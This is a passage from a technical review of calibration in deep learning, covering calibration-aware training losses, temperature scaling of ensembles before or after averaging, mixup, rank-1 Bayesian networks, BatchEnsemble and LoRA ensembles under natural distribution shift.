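### Five training losses on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest test of simpler losses, combining each of five training losses with each of ten post-training corrections on their eight natural-shift tasks. The losses were plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing with entropy regularisation, and focal loss. They trained 420 models in total, including ensemble members and networks that started from pretrained weights. They chose the strengths of smoothing and regularisation by average calibration on unshifted data, then kept them fixed across all tasks. This restriction is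 realistic because a user cannot tune a loss on a shift that has not happened yet.

Without any correction after training, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, two collections of photographs whose subpopulations differ between training and test, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone, which fits the calculation above, where the combination limited confidence more than either method did. Accuracy was about the same for all five losses. In networks that started from pretrained weights, the combination had the best uncorrected calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but its calibration on unshifted data was often worse.

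Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between the training losses after nearly all the corrections, and they conclude that calibration during training is unnecessary for anyone who calibrates afterwards. Their test compared dozens of combinations of loss and correction at once, so it could easily have missed small differences. Their advice still seems sound, because a correction after training is easier to add and change than a loss.

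This conclusion seems to conflict only partly with that of Karandikar and colleagues, who found that calibration losses did better under shift than cross-entropy with temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that the combined method, without any correction, was not significantly different from the corrections fitted with texture photographs. A good training loss can therefore compete with cross-entropy plus a correction. The studies differ on whether the loss still helps when both networks receive the same correction, but they tested different losses on different kinds of shift. Researchers are still developing such losses; *Calibration in One Go* (2026), for example, concerns learning accuracy and calibration jointly.

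### The limits of training on clean data

A simple case shows why a later correction can erase the effect of a training loss. Suppose that a new loss multiplies every logit by 0.5. The temperature fitted afterwards will also be half as large, and since

$$\frac{0.5\,z}{0.5\,T} = \frac{z}{T},$$

the final probabilities are the same as without the new loss. The loss keeps an advantage only if it changes the gaps of some images relative to others. On CIFAR-100, the fitted temperature fell from 2.1 with cross-entropy to 1.1 with label smoothing or focal loss, so these losses had already done much of the temperature's work.

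A training loss can fall short under shift. In the earlier two-class example, training that halves all the gaps has the same effect as a temperature of 2, which leaves the network overconfident by 22 points on blurred photographs. The training loss never includes blurred photographs, so it doesn't penalise this overconfidence. AvUC could in principle do better, because it trains the network to be less certain on inputs that resemble its mistakes. But this helps only if the shifted images that the network gets wrong also resemble those mistakes.

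A single ordinary network also provides no measure of disagreement, so its entropy has no separate term for epistemic uncertainty. It gains no accuracy from averaging. The members of an ensemble can still be trained with a calibration loss, and Karandikar and colleagues describe ensembles and Bayesian networks as complementary to their method.

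## Do ensembles still need temperature scaling?

Averaging the predictions of calibrated ensemble members gives an underconfident ensemble whenever the members disagree. The ensemble may therefore need its own temperature, even if a training loss or a temperature has already calibrated each member separately. This temperature is often below 1, which raises confidence.

### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

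Suppose an ensemble averages the predictions of two members on a two-class problem. Each member is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated. They agree on 80% of inputs. On the other 20%, exactly one of them is right, and because they are equally accurate, each is right on 10% of all inputs. Each member's other correct answers, 70% of all inputs, come from inputs on which they agree. When they agree, the ensemble is therefore right in 0.70/0.80 = 87.5% of cases, but its confidence is still 0.8. When they disagree, it gives each class a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, all from underconfidence.

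Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version for two classes. With $y$ equal to 1 or 0 and $p$ the predicted probability of class 1, they define a score for the deviation from calibration,

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

The first part is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error one would expect if $p$ were correct. The score is positive for an overconfident classifier, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. For the equally weighted average $\bar p$ of $K$ members,

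$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{DC}(p_k) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k} \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_j - p_k)^2\bigr].$$

The last term measures disagreement and is never negative. If all members are calibrated, the first term is zero, so the ensemble is underconfident whenever two members differ. In the example, the ensemble's score is −0.036. The proof needs only the usual definition of calibration, that accuracy matches confidence at each level of confidence. Rahaman and Thiery describe a calibrated classifier more strictly, as one that gives the true probability for every input, but any two such members would be identical.

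A simple bound covers any number of classes. Because averaging never raises mean confidence, calibrated members give

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ensemble}} - \text{conf}_{\text{ensemble}} \;\ge\; \text{acc}_{\text{ensemble}} - \text{acc}_{\text{members}}.$$

An ensemble that is five points more accurate than its calibrated members is thus at least five points underconfident.

The formula for DC also explains why ensembles usually look well calibrated. Ordinary networks are overconfident, so the first term is positive, and disagreement between members lowers DC. DC is zero only if the members' overconfidence happens to equal their disagreement.

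### Where to put the temperature

There are three ways to combine temperature scaling with averaging. The first fits a temperature $T_k$ to each member's own NLL and then averages the scaled predictions:

$$p^{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{softmax}(z_k / T_k).$$

The second averages first and then scales the result, which Rahaman and Thiery call "pool-then-calibrate":

$$p^{\text{after}} = \text{softmax}\bigl(\log \bar p \,/\, T\bigr).$$

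The third divides all the members' logits by one shared temperature before averaging, and chooses the temperature that gives the ensemble the lowest NLL:

$$p^{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{softmax}(z_k / T).$$

In the two-member example, scaling each member separately changes nothing, because each is already calibrated. Scaling after averaging needs a temperature of $\ln 4 / \ln 7 \approx 0.71$ to raise 0.8 to 0.875, and it leaves predictions of 0.5 unchanged. Applying a shared temperature of 0.71 before averaging gives the same calibrated ensemble, but its members are overconfident, each with 87.5% confidence and 80% accuracy.

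Temperature scaling is certain to preserve an ensemble's predicted class only if it is applied after averaging. Suppose three members have logit gaps of 4, −1 and −1 in favour of the first of two classes. Their average probability for that class is 0.51. Scaling each member with a shared temperature of 0.5 before averaging lowers it to 0.41, which changes the prediction. This happens because sharpening barely affects the first member, which is already almost certain, but makes the other two much more confident in the second class. Such changes are rare in practice.

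### Results without a shift

Rahaman and Thiery tested the order of operations on the full CIFAR-100 dataset:

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| single networks, scaled separately | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

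Temperature scaling the networks separately made each of them much better calibrated but more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, to 0.132. The ensemble is 7.6 points more accurate than its members, which accounts for over half of that error. The rest comes from the ensemble's lower confidence.

Even the unscaled ensemble seems to be underconfident. Its members' mean confidence is at most about 81%, so with an accuracy of 78.4% the ensemble can be overconfident by only two or three points on average, which is less than its ECE. Rahaman and Thiery also report that their fitted ensemble temperatures were always below 1. Averaging apparently took these networks from about ten points overconfident to several points underconfident, a change of direction that the lower ECE does not show.

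Wu and Gales reached a similar conclusion in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021). According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, they showed that calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated ensemble, and they fitted their temperatures by minimising ECE instead of NLL.

The joint-calibration study, from November 2025, repeated the comparison on four kinds of data. It used ensembles of four networks for CIFAR-10 and NCI1 (chemical compounds represented as graphs), and ensembles of eight for Covertype (tabular forest data) and AG News (news articles). The table gives the ECE with 5% of the training data held out for fitting.

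| Data | Members, unscaled | Members, scaled separately | Ensemble, unscaled | Ensemble, members scaled separately | Ensemble, shared temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

On AG News, separate scaling more than halved the members' ECE but doubled the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, it also helped the members and hurt the ensemble, though the effects were smaller. The shared temperature did at least as well as separate scaling on all four datasets, but it improved on the unscaled ensemble only on CIFAR-10 and, marginally, on Covertype. On NCI1 it made calibration worse. The study also lists AG News as a success, but its tables show no clear improvement there for any size of held-out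 set.

An ordinary ensemble may gain little from temperature scaling. The study found no consistent benefit from scaling when it used the ensemble's validation NLL to decide when to stop training. Stopping this way lets the members train past their individual best points, which generally worsens their calibration but improves the ensemble. Tuning weight decay (the L2 penalty) for the ensemble had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a slightly weaker penalty lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 while the members' ECE rose slightly.

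Fitting the temperature on too few held-out images can also make an ensemble's predictions worse. On CIFAR-10, a shared temperature fitted on 50 images raised the ensemble's mean NLL from 0.129 to 0.544, and one fitted on 100 images raised it to 1.052, with enormous variation between runs. With 250 images the problem disappeared. A likely cause is that an ensemble with 96% accuracy sometimes classifies the whole held-out set correctly, and then the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Rahaman and Thiery could work with 50 images because their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on only about 1,000 images, misclassified roughly a third of the held-out images.

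In both studies, a shared temperature and scaling after averaging performed almost equally well. Rahaman and Thiery also tried replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, but found no consistent gain. Scaling after averaging is the simplest choice, since it needs only the ensemble's final probabilities.

### Mixup and other augmentation

The need for a temperature is greater when training has already lowered the members' confidence. Mixup, a popular form of data augmentation, blends two training images and their labels:

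$$x_\star = \gamma x + (1-\gamma)x', \qquad y_\star = \gamma y + (1-\gamma)y'.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.7, a cat blended with a dog gets a label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly images are mixed, and $\alpha = 1$ makes every value of $\gamma$ equally likely. With ten equally common classes, the largest entry in the label then averages only 0.775. At test time the network sees unmixed images, and Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained with mixup are typically underconfident on them. They trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\alpha = 1$:

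| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network, ordinary augmentation | 63.7% | 0.207 | 1.51 |
| single network, with mixup | 66.5% | 0.070 | 1.03 |
| 30 networks with mixup, averaged | 70.7% | 0.139 | 0.96 |
| 30 networks with mixup, averaged and then scaled | 69.9% | 0.033 | 0.91 |

(The scaled ensemble is slightly less accurate because it trained on 950 images and used the other 50 to fit the temperature.)

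Mixup and averaging each improved the NLL, but together they lowered confidence too far, and averaging doubled the ECE. Scaling with a single temperature corrected this and kept the benefits of both. It also made mixup more useful, since the scaled ensemble did better with mixup than without.

Most of the damage occurs with only a few members. If every pair of members disagrees by the same average amount $d = \mathbb{E}[(p_j - p_k)^2]$, the disagreement term in the DC formula equals

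$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)\, d,$$

so four members already reach three-quarters of the limit. Rahaman and Thiery's measurements follow this pattern closely, although they concern ECE with ten classes. Compared with a single network, the ECE rose by 0.051 with four members, 0.061 with eight and 0.066 with 15.

Averaging can also raise calibration error when the networks aren't trained independently. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, averaging over dropout passes raised the ECE from 0.049 to 0.091. SWAG, which samples networks from a Gaussian fitted around one trained solution, raised it from 0.033 to 0.055. Both methods, like a rank-1 BNN, add noise around a trained network.

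Wen, Jerfel and colleagues reported the same conflict in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2021), for both BatchEnsemble and ordinary ensembles. Their remedy, CAMixup, adjusts mixup separately for each class. It is more flexible than a temperature, which has to raise or lower confidence for all classes together, even if the ensemble is underconfident on some and overconfident on others. But CAMixup has to be applied during training, whereas a temperature can be added to an ensemble that is already trained.

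### Why the best order changes under shift

Roschewitz and colleagues recommend the opposite order for shifted data, scaling the members before averaging. For each of eight tasks, they built ensembles of three classifiers drawn at random from the networks they had trained, so the members often had different architectures. Scaling before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted test sets than scaling afterwards. On unshifted data, scaling afterwards was better for five of the eight tasks.

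Extending the two-member example reproduces this pattern. Suppose a shift lowers each member's accuracy from 80% to 70% or 60%, the share of inputs on which they agree falls by the same amount, and their confidence stays at 80%. When the members agree, the ensemble is right 78.6% or 66.7% of the time, respectively. The last row assumes that the temperatures also account for unrelated images, which lowers the members' confidence to 75%.

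| Method | ECE, clean (accuracy 80%) | ECE, mild shift (70%) | ECE, strong shift (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one scaled network | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| scale members, then average | 0.060 (under) | 0.010 (over) | 0.080 (over) |
| average, then scale | 0 | 0.063 (over) | 0.125 (over) |
| scale members with unrelated images, then average | 0.100 (under) | 0.025 (under) | 0.050 (over) |

Scaling each member before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident on clean data, so its accuracy can fall further under shift before it becomes overconfident. Scaling after averaging removes this margin because it fits the ensemble's confidence to its accuracy on clean data.

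The two recommendations therefore don't conflict, because they concern different questions. The joint-calibration study tested calibration only on clean data, as did most of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Rahaman and Thiery also found that overconfidence increases with an image's distance from the training set, with or without mixup, as one would expect if scaling first works better under shift.

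One of their results seems to conflict with this. With Gaussian noise on the CIFAR-10 test images, the mixup ensemble had an ECE of 0.151 unscaled and 0.017 when scaled after averaging. But the noise lowered the ensemble's accuracy only to 64.6%, so this was a mild shift, and the ensemble was evidently still underconfident. They did not test separate scaling on these images.

The order of averaging and scaling probably matters less than the confidence it produces. In the example, averaging first and then using a temperature of 1 gives exactly the same predictions as scaling the members first. Scaling the members separately amounts to choosing a higher temperature for the ensemble than clean data justify, and how much higher depends on how much the members disagree. That increase may not suit a particular shift. A user who expects shifted data could also average first and then choose a higher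 temperature, which would make the sacrifice on clean data explicit.

This also helps explain why adding texture photographs to the fitting data helped single networks but often harmed ensembles. The harm was greater on clean data than on shifted data, and occurred whether Roschewitz and colleagues scaled before or after averaging. In the table, the extra reduction in confidence helps only under the strong shift. Under the mild shift, averaging has already removed most of the overconfidence, so the extra reduction makes the ensemble underconfident.

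Lowering the members' confidence during training involves the same trade-off. Without temperature scaling, ensembles whose members were trained with label smoothing plus entropy regularisation had substantially better ECE and Brier scores under shift than cross-entropy ensembles on all eight tasks, but worse ECE on clean data on five of them. Under shift, scaling the members before averaging was again better than scaling afterwards. Roschewitz and colleagues did not report results for ensembles trained with label smoothing alone.

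### What follows for rank-1 networks

For a rank-1 ensemble, the order of scaling and averaging matters only if the members disagree. The disagreement term in the DC formula is 0.15 for the earlier pair of probabilities that matched Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble (0.90 and 0.35), but only 0.004 for the pair that matched their BatchEnsemble (0.90 and 0.81). With so little disagreement, averaging barely changes the ensemble's confidence, so all three ways of scaling give nearly the same result, and scaling the members first leaves almost no margin for a shift.

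But BatchEnsemble's members don't have to be this similar. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* trained BatchEnsemble with four members on CIFAR-10 and varied only the starting values of the factors. The same held-out images determined when to stop training each network in the table.

| Starting values | Error | NLL | ECE | Disagreement (JSD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
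| normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.440 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 10.2% | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| random signs | 7.9% | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.106 |
| deep ensemble, for comparison | 6.7% | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.086 |

With random signs as starting values, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed even more than independent networks, although the ensemble was less accurate. The versions with normally distributed factors stopped training after 12 to 14 epochs, compared with 40 for random signs, which may explain their high error. In other runs they trained for more than 50 epochs and reached an error of about 8%, but their disagreement was still below 0.02. Starting values may therefore explain much of the near-zero disagreement that Zamyatin and colleagues found using normally distributed factors with a standard deviation of 0.5. These results are for clean images, so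 they don't show whether random signs also help under shift.

A BatchEnsemble with random signs should therefore be scaled like a deep ensemble, with a temperature fitted to its averaged predictions. All its members also need the same held-out images. When the study gave each member a different held-out set, the versions with normally distributed factors performed almost as well on those images as on the training images, but much worse on the test set. The other members had trained on each member's held-out images, and information about those images evidently leaked through the shared weights. A temperature fitted on these images would be too low. Random signs largely avoided this leak, but using the same held-out set for all members rules it out.

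For a rank-1 BNN, the temperature should also be fitted with the same number of samples used for prediction. Averaging over more samples adds disagreement and lowers confidence, so a temperature fitted with four predictions per image may be too high for 100. Rahaman and Thiery suggest that the underconfidence of averaged predictions may also contribute to the cold-posterior effect, in which Bayesian networks predict better when their posterior is artificially sharpened. If so, a rank-1 BNN could need a temperature below 1 on clean data, but they did not test this.

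None of these three studies fits a temperature to a rank-1 model. The joint-calibration study tests BatchEnsemble and temperature scaling separately, and the other two include no rank-1 models. It therefore remains unknown whether a temperature fitted on clean images preserves a rank-1 BNN's advantage on corrupted ones, and whether label smoothing or mixup makes a rank-1 BNN underconfident. The first question can be answered without new training, using a trained network's stored predictions on a held-out set and on the corrupted images.

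## Do the results hold on natural shifts and pretrained models?

Nearly all the evidence for rank-1 BNNs so far comes from artificially corrupted images and from networks trained from scratch. Seligmann and colleagues tested them on six of the WILDS datasets, which have natural shifts. Five of the six tasks start from a pretrained network. The tasks are:

- PovertyMap: estimate the wealth of an area in Africa from satellite images
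- iWildCam: recognise 182 animal species in photographs from new camera locations
- FMoW: sort satellite images from other years into 62 kinds of building and land use
- RxRx1: tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, in new experimental batches
- CivilComments: detect toxic comments, scored on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy
- Amazon: predict star ratings from the text of new reviewers

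The table gives the signed ECE on the shifted test data. Negative values mean overconfidence. PovertyMap is a regression task, so its row uses a related measure, explained below. "Plain variational" means an independent Gaussian for each weight that the method treats as random.

| Task | Single network | Deep ensemble | Plain variational | Rank-1 BNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PovertyMap | −0.382 | −0.283 | −0.333 | −0.212 |
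| iWildCam | −0.140 | −0.015 | −0.093 | −0.076 |
| FMoW, all regions | −0.353 | −0.128 | −0.293 | −0.328 |
| RxRx1 | −0.262 | −0.061 | −0.045 | −0.078 |
| CivilComments, worst group | −0.353 | −0.349 | −0.361 | −0.373 |
| Amazon | −0.067 | −0.058 | −0.154 | −0.173 |

The second table gives accuracy on the same data, except for PovertyMap, where it gives the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and true wealth.

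| Task | Single network | Deep ensemble | Plain variational | Rank-1 BNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| iWildCam | 70.8% | 75.2% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| FMoW, all regions | 51.8% | 56.9% | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| RxRx1 | 8.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Amazon | 65.5% | 65.9% | 69.5% | 69.5% |

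The rank-1 BNN is the best calibrated of the four on PovertyMap and the worst on both text tasks, partly because Seligmann and colleagues applied it differently. On PovertyMap, they put rank-1 factors throughout the network and trained it from scratch. On the five fine-tuning tasks, they used both variational methods only in the final classification layers.

### Poverty from satellite images

For regression, calibration concerns intervals instead of classes. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. If $p_{\text{obs}}(\rho)$ is the share of true values that fall inside the network's $\rho$-intervals, the signed quantile calibration error is

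$$\text{sQCE} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(p_{\text{obs}}(\rho_m) - \rho_m\bigr),$$

averaged here over ten levels. A negative value means that the intervals are too narrow.

The rank-1 BNN had an error of −0.212, compared with −0.283 for the deep ensemble, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. It also had the best log-likelihood per image, and its correlation was about as good as the others'. It used five components, the same as the number of networks in the ensemble. Training it took 3.9 times as long as training a single network, so it saved far more memory than training time.

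Seligmann and colleagues fixed the assumed noise in each prediction at a standard deviation of 0.1, the value to which a single network converges in training. This made a single network almost certain to be overconfident on the shifted images, where the typical error was about 0.5. Its 90% interval extended only 0.16 to each side of its prediction, and with normally distributed errors of that size it would contain the truth about a quarter of the time. Wider intervals could come only from disagreement between sampled predictions. The result is good evidence that the rank-1 components disagreed more than five separate networks did, though a larger noise setting might have achieved some of the same calibration.

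### Fine-tuned image networks

On iWildCam and FMoW, Seligmann and colleagues found the rank-1 BNN about as well calibrated as plain variational inference and concluded that its components don't capture distinct solutions during fine-tuning. The deep ensemble was far better calibrated on both datasets. The rank-1 BNN still had a better NLL than plain variational inference (1.20 against 1.54 on iWildCam, 3.00 against 4.25 on FMoW), and it was almost as accurate as the ensemble on iWildCam.

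The conclusion about distinct solutions is weaker than it sounds, because the components differed only in the last layer. With features $x$ from the shared network, component $k$ computes the logit of class $c$ as

$$z_c = r_{k,c} \sum_j W_{cj}\, s_{k,j}\, x_j.$$

It can reweight features and rescale whole classes but, like the linear classifiers in Lehmann and colleagues' satellite study, it can't compute new features. Each member of the deep ensemble, by contrast, was a fully fine-tuned network.

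On the cell images of RxRx1, the rank-1 BNN was only half as accurate as the single network. Its signed ECE was closer to zero, at −0.078 against −0.262, only because its mean confidence had dropped to 12%. Its NLL was 7.58, worse than the 7.04 that a predictor would get by giving all 1,139 classes equal probability. Most of the other variational methods failed in the same way. Neither a narrower prior nor a lower weight on the KL term closed the gap for plain variational inference.

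### More accurate and more overconfident on text

For the two text tasks, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Variational inference raised accuracy substantially. On Amazon reviews, the rank-1 BNN reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the single network. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy, it reached 52.7%, compared with 45.3%. Plain variational inference did equally well, so the rank-1 BNN's multiple components did not improve accuracy further.

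On the Amazon reviews, the rank-1 BNN's accuracy was four points higher than the single network's, but its mean confidence was 15 points higher, at 87% compared with 72%. These confidence figures follow from the signed ECE, which is accuracy minus mean confidence. The NLL worsened from 0.82 to 0.92. On the worst group of CivilComments, accuracy rose by 12 points, but the NLL worsened from 1.46 to 2.07. Both values are worse than the 0.69 that comes from predicting 50% for every comment.

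The gain in accuracy from variational inference is hard to explain. Seligmann and colleagues considered whether it came from weaker regularisation, but reducing the L2 penalty on a single network only made up part of the difference. They also tried restricting dropout and SWAG to the last layers, as they had done with variational inference, but neither became as accurate. SWAG had the best calibration on CivilComments, with a signed ECE of −0.184 on the worst group, though it was underconfident by 15 points when averaged over all groups.

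On Amazon reviews from familiar reviewers, the rank-1 BNN's signed ECE was already −0.147, close to the −0.173 for new reviewers. A temperature fitted on the familiar reviewers' reviews would probably have removed most of the calibration error for both groups. This estimate is calculated from the published values, since the comparison included no temperature-scaled methods.

### Why ensembles gained nothing on text

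Deep ensembles of DistilBERT were no more accurate than single networks and hardly better calibrated. The signed ECE again shows what happened to confidence:

| Task | Mean confidence, single network | Mean confidence, deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| FMoW | 87.1% | 69.7% |
| Amazon | 72.2% | 71.7% |

Averaging the five members' predictions barely lowered confidence on Amazon, so the members must almost always have chosen the same rating or, where they disagreed, given the competing ratings nearly equal probabilities.

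Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members stayed similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights and ended up in the same region of solutions. But the members of their image ensembles also started from one checkpoint, differing only in their new last layers, and ensembling still helped a great deal there. They think too little training is an unlikely cause, because CivilComments took 84,000 parameter updates and iWildCam 97,000. However, the learning rate on the text tasks was only a third of that on iWildCam, so each update probably changed the weights less. They also say the failure may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tested.

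Ensembles of variational networks were a partial exception. On Amazon, averaging five of them improved the signed ECE from −0.154 to −0.105 and gave the best NLL of any method, 0.748. So the members can differ on this task even when they start from the same weights.

### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Seligmann and colleagues also compared each method's predictions with those of HMC, the compute-intensive sampler that comes closest to the true posterior. They used published HMC samples for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and trained the other methods on the same architecture, with rank-1 factors throughout the network. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For example, if a method assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and HMC assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3.

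| Method | Accuracy, clean | Signed ECE, clean | Distance to HMC, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | Signed ECE, severity 5 | NLL, severity 5 | Distance to HMC, severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network | 92.5% | −0.045 | 0.172 | 68.9% | −0.217 | 1.49 | 0.390 |
| deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.003 | 0.144 | 73.3% | −0.075 | 0.94 | 0.310 |
| plain variational | 89.8% | −0.046 | 0.161 | 58.4% | −0.268 | 2.41 | 0.353 |
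| rank-1 BNN | 88.1% | 0.041 | 0.116 | 67.3% | −0.024 | 1.01 | 0.262 |
| HMC | 90.3% | 0.068 | 0 | 59.2% | −0.054 | 1.23 | 0 |

The rank-1 BNN matched HMC more closely than the deep ensemble did at every severity, though ensembles of two other Bayesian methods came closer still. This seems to support explaining the rank-1 BNN's calibration by a better approximation to the posterior. But at severity 5 it was eight points more accurate than HMC and also better calibrated, so similarity to HMC alone can't explain these results. Some of the resemblance may come from confidence alone, since HMC is underconfident on clean images, and so are the rank-1 BNN and several of the other methods close to HMC. Seligmann and colleagues warn that similar predictions don't prove similar distributions over weights. They also note that critics doubt whether these HMC samples represent the posterior well, because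 separate runs of the sampler disagreed.

The table also provides an independent check of Dusenberry and colleagues' results on corrupted CIFAR-10. The rank-1 BNN again had a far lower calibration error than a single network, and at severity 5 its error was also lower than the deep ensemble's. But on clean images it was underconfident and lost four points of accuracy, a loss that Dusenberry and colleagues had not seen with their larger network. The deep ensemble had the better NLL both on clean images and at severity 5.

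### BatchEnsemble in large pretrained models

The rank-1 BNN did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 and PovertyMap, the only two tasks on which it covered the whole network and was trained from scratch. These results don't show whether rank-1 factors work throughout a pretrained network. The main early attempt was *Plex*, in which Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) used BatchEnsemble to extend two families of pretrained transformers with up to a billion parameters, one for images and one for text. They evaluated the models on 40 datasets, covering calibration, shifted inputs, unknown classes and learning from few examples, and reported large improvements over the state of the art at the time, without tuning for each task.

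*Plex* added BatchEnsemble layers during both pretraining and fine-tuning, but only in a few of the encoder's last layers. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) applied the recipe to a much larger model. Because pretraining was so expensive, it added BatchEnsemble only at fine-tuning, with two members, and in nearly all dense layers. The results on part of the *Plex* benchmark went in opposite directions:

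| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| large ViT | 70.1% | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| the same size, with the *Plex* recipe | 71.3% | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| ViT with 22 billion parameters | 83.7% | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| the same, with BatchEnsemble from fine-tuning on | 81.0% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

A version of the largest model with a different final layer did equally badly. Adding the factors late may be the cause, but the two experiments also differ in model size and layer placement. The largest model's ECE was already 0.01 without any ensemble, so there was little to improve.

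Adding rank-1 factors to a pretrained network creates a difficulty that doesn't arise when training from scratch. Random signs gave BatchEnsemble its most diverse members in earlier experiments, but in a pretrained layer they reverse about half the weights and destroy most of what the layer has learned. Factors close to 1 preserve the pretrained weights but leave the members nearly identical.

### Adding a matrix instead of rescaling one

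Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, avoids this difficulty. It freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction has rank at most $r$. (This $r$ is a number, unlike the vector in a rank-1 factor.) In an ensemble, each member can have its own $B_k$ and $A_k$. BatchEnsemble instead rescales the shared matrix, which changes the weights by

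$$W_k - W = W \circ \bigl(r_k s_k^\top - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a matrix of ones. This change depends on $W$ and can have full rank.

Neither form contains the other. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A rank-1 adapter can turn $W$ into $C$ because the two matrices differ in a single entry. Rank-1 factors can't, because they multiply the existing weights and a zero weight stays zero. The factors $r = (2, 3)$ and $s = (1, 1)$ turn $W$ into $D$, but a rank-1 adapter can't, because $D - W$ has rank 2. Factors can strengthen, weaken or reverse only the connections a layer already has, while an adapter can add new ones. A small adapter also leaves the pretrained layer almost intact.

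The adapter needs more parameters than the rank-1 vectors. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a typical size in a medium-sized transformer, a pair of rank-1 vectors has 1,536 parameters and a rank-8 adapter has 12,288, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself.

### Ensembles of adapters

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) gave each ensemble member separate adapters in the attention layers of a pretrained image transformer. The paper compared this method with BatchEnsemble and with an explicit ensemble, in which every member starts from the same pretrained weights and is fully fine-tuned. Each ensemble had 16 members. HAM10000 is a collection of skin lesion photographs.

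| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | HAM10000 accuracy | HAM10000 ECE | HAM10000 NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network, all weights fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.18 | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.14 |
| single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.67 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.57 |
| BatchEnsemble | 68.8% | 0.102 | 1.09 | 76.8% | 0.064 | 0.65 |
| explicit ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.75 | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.54 |
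| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.59 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.34 |

BatchEnsemble was seven to eight points less accurate than a single network, which is consistent with its poor results in the 22-billion-parameter model. LoRA-Ensemble was the most accurate method and had the best NLL on both datasets.

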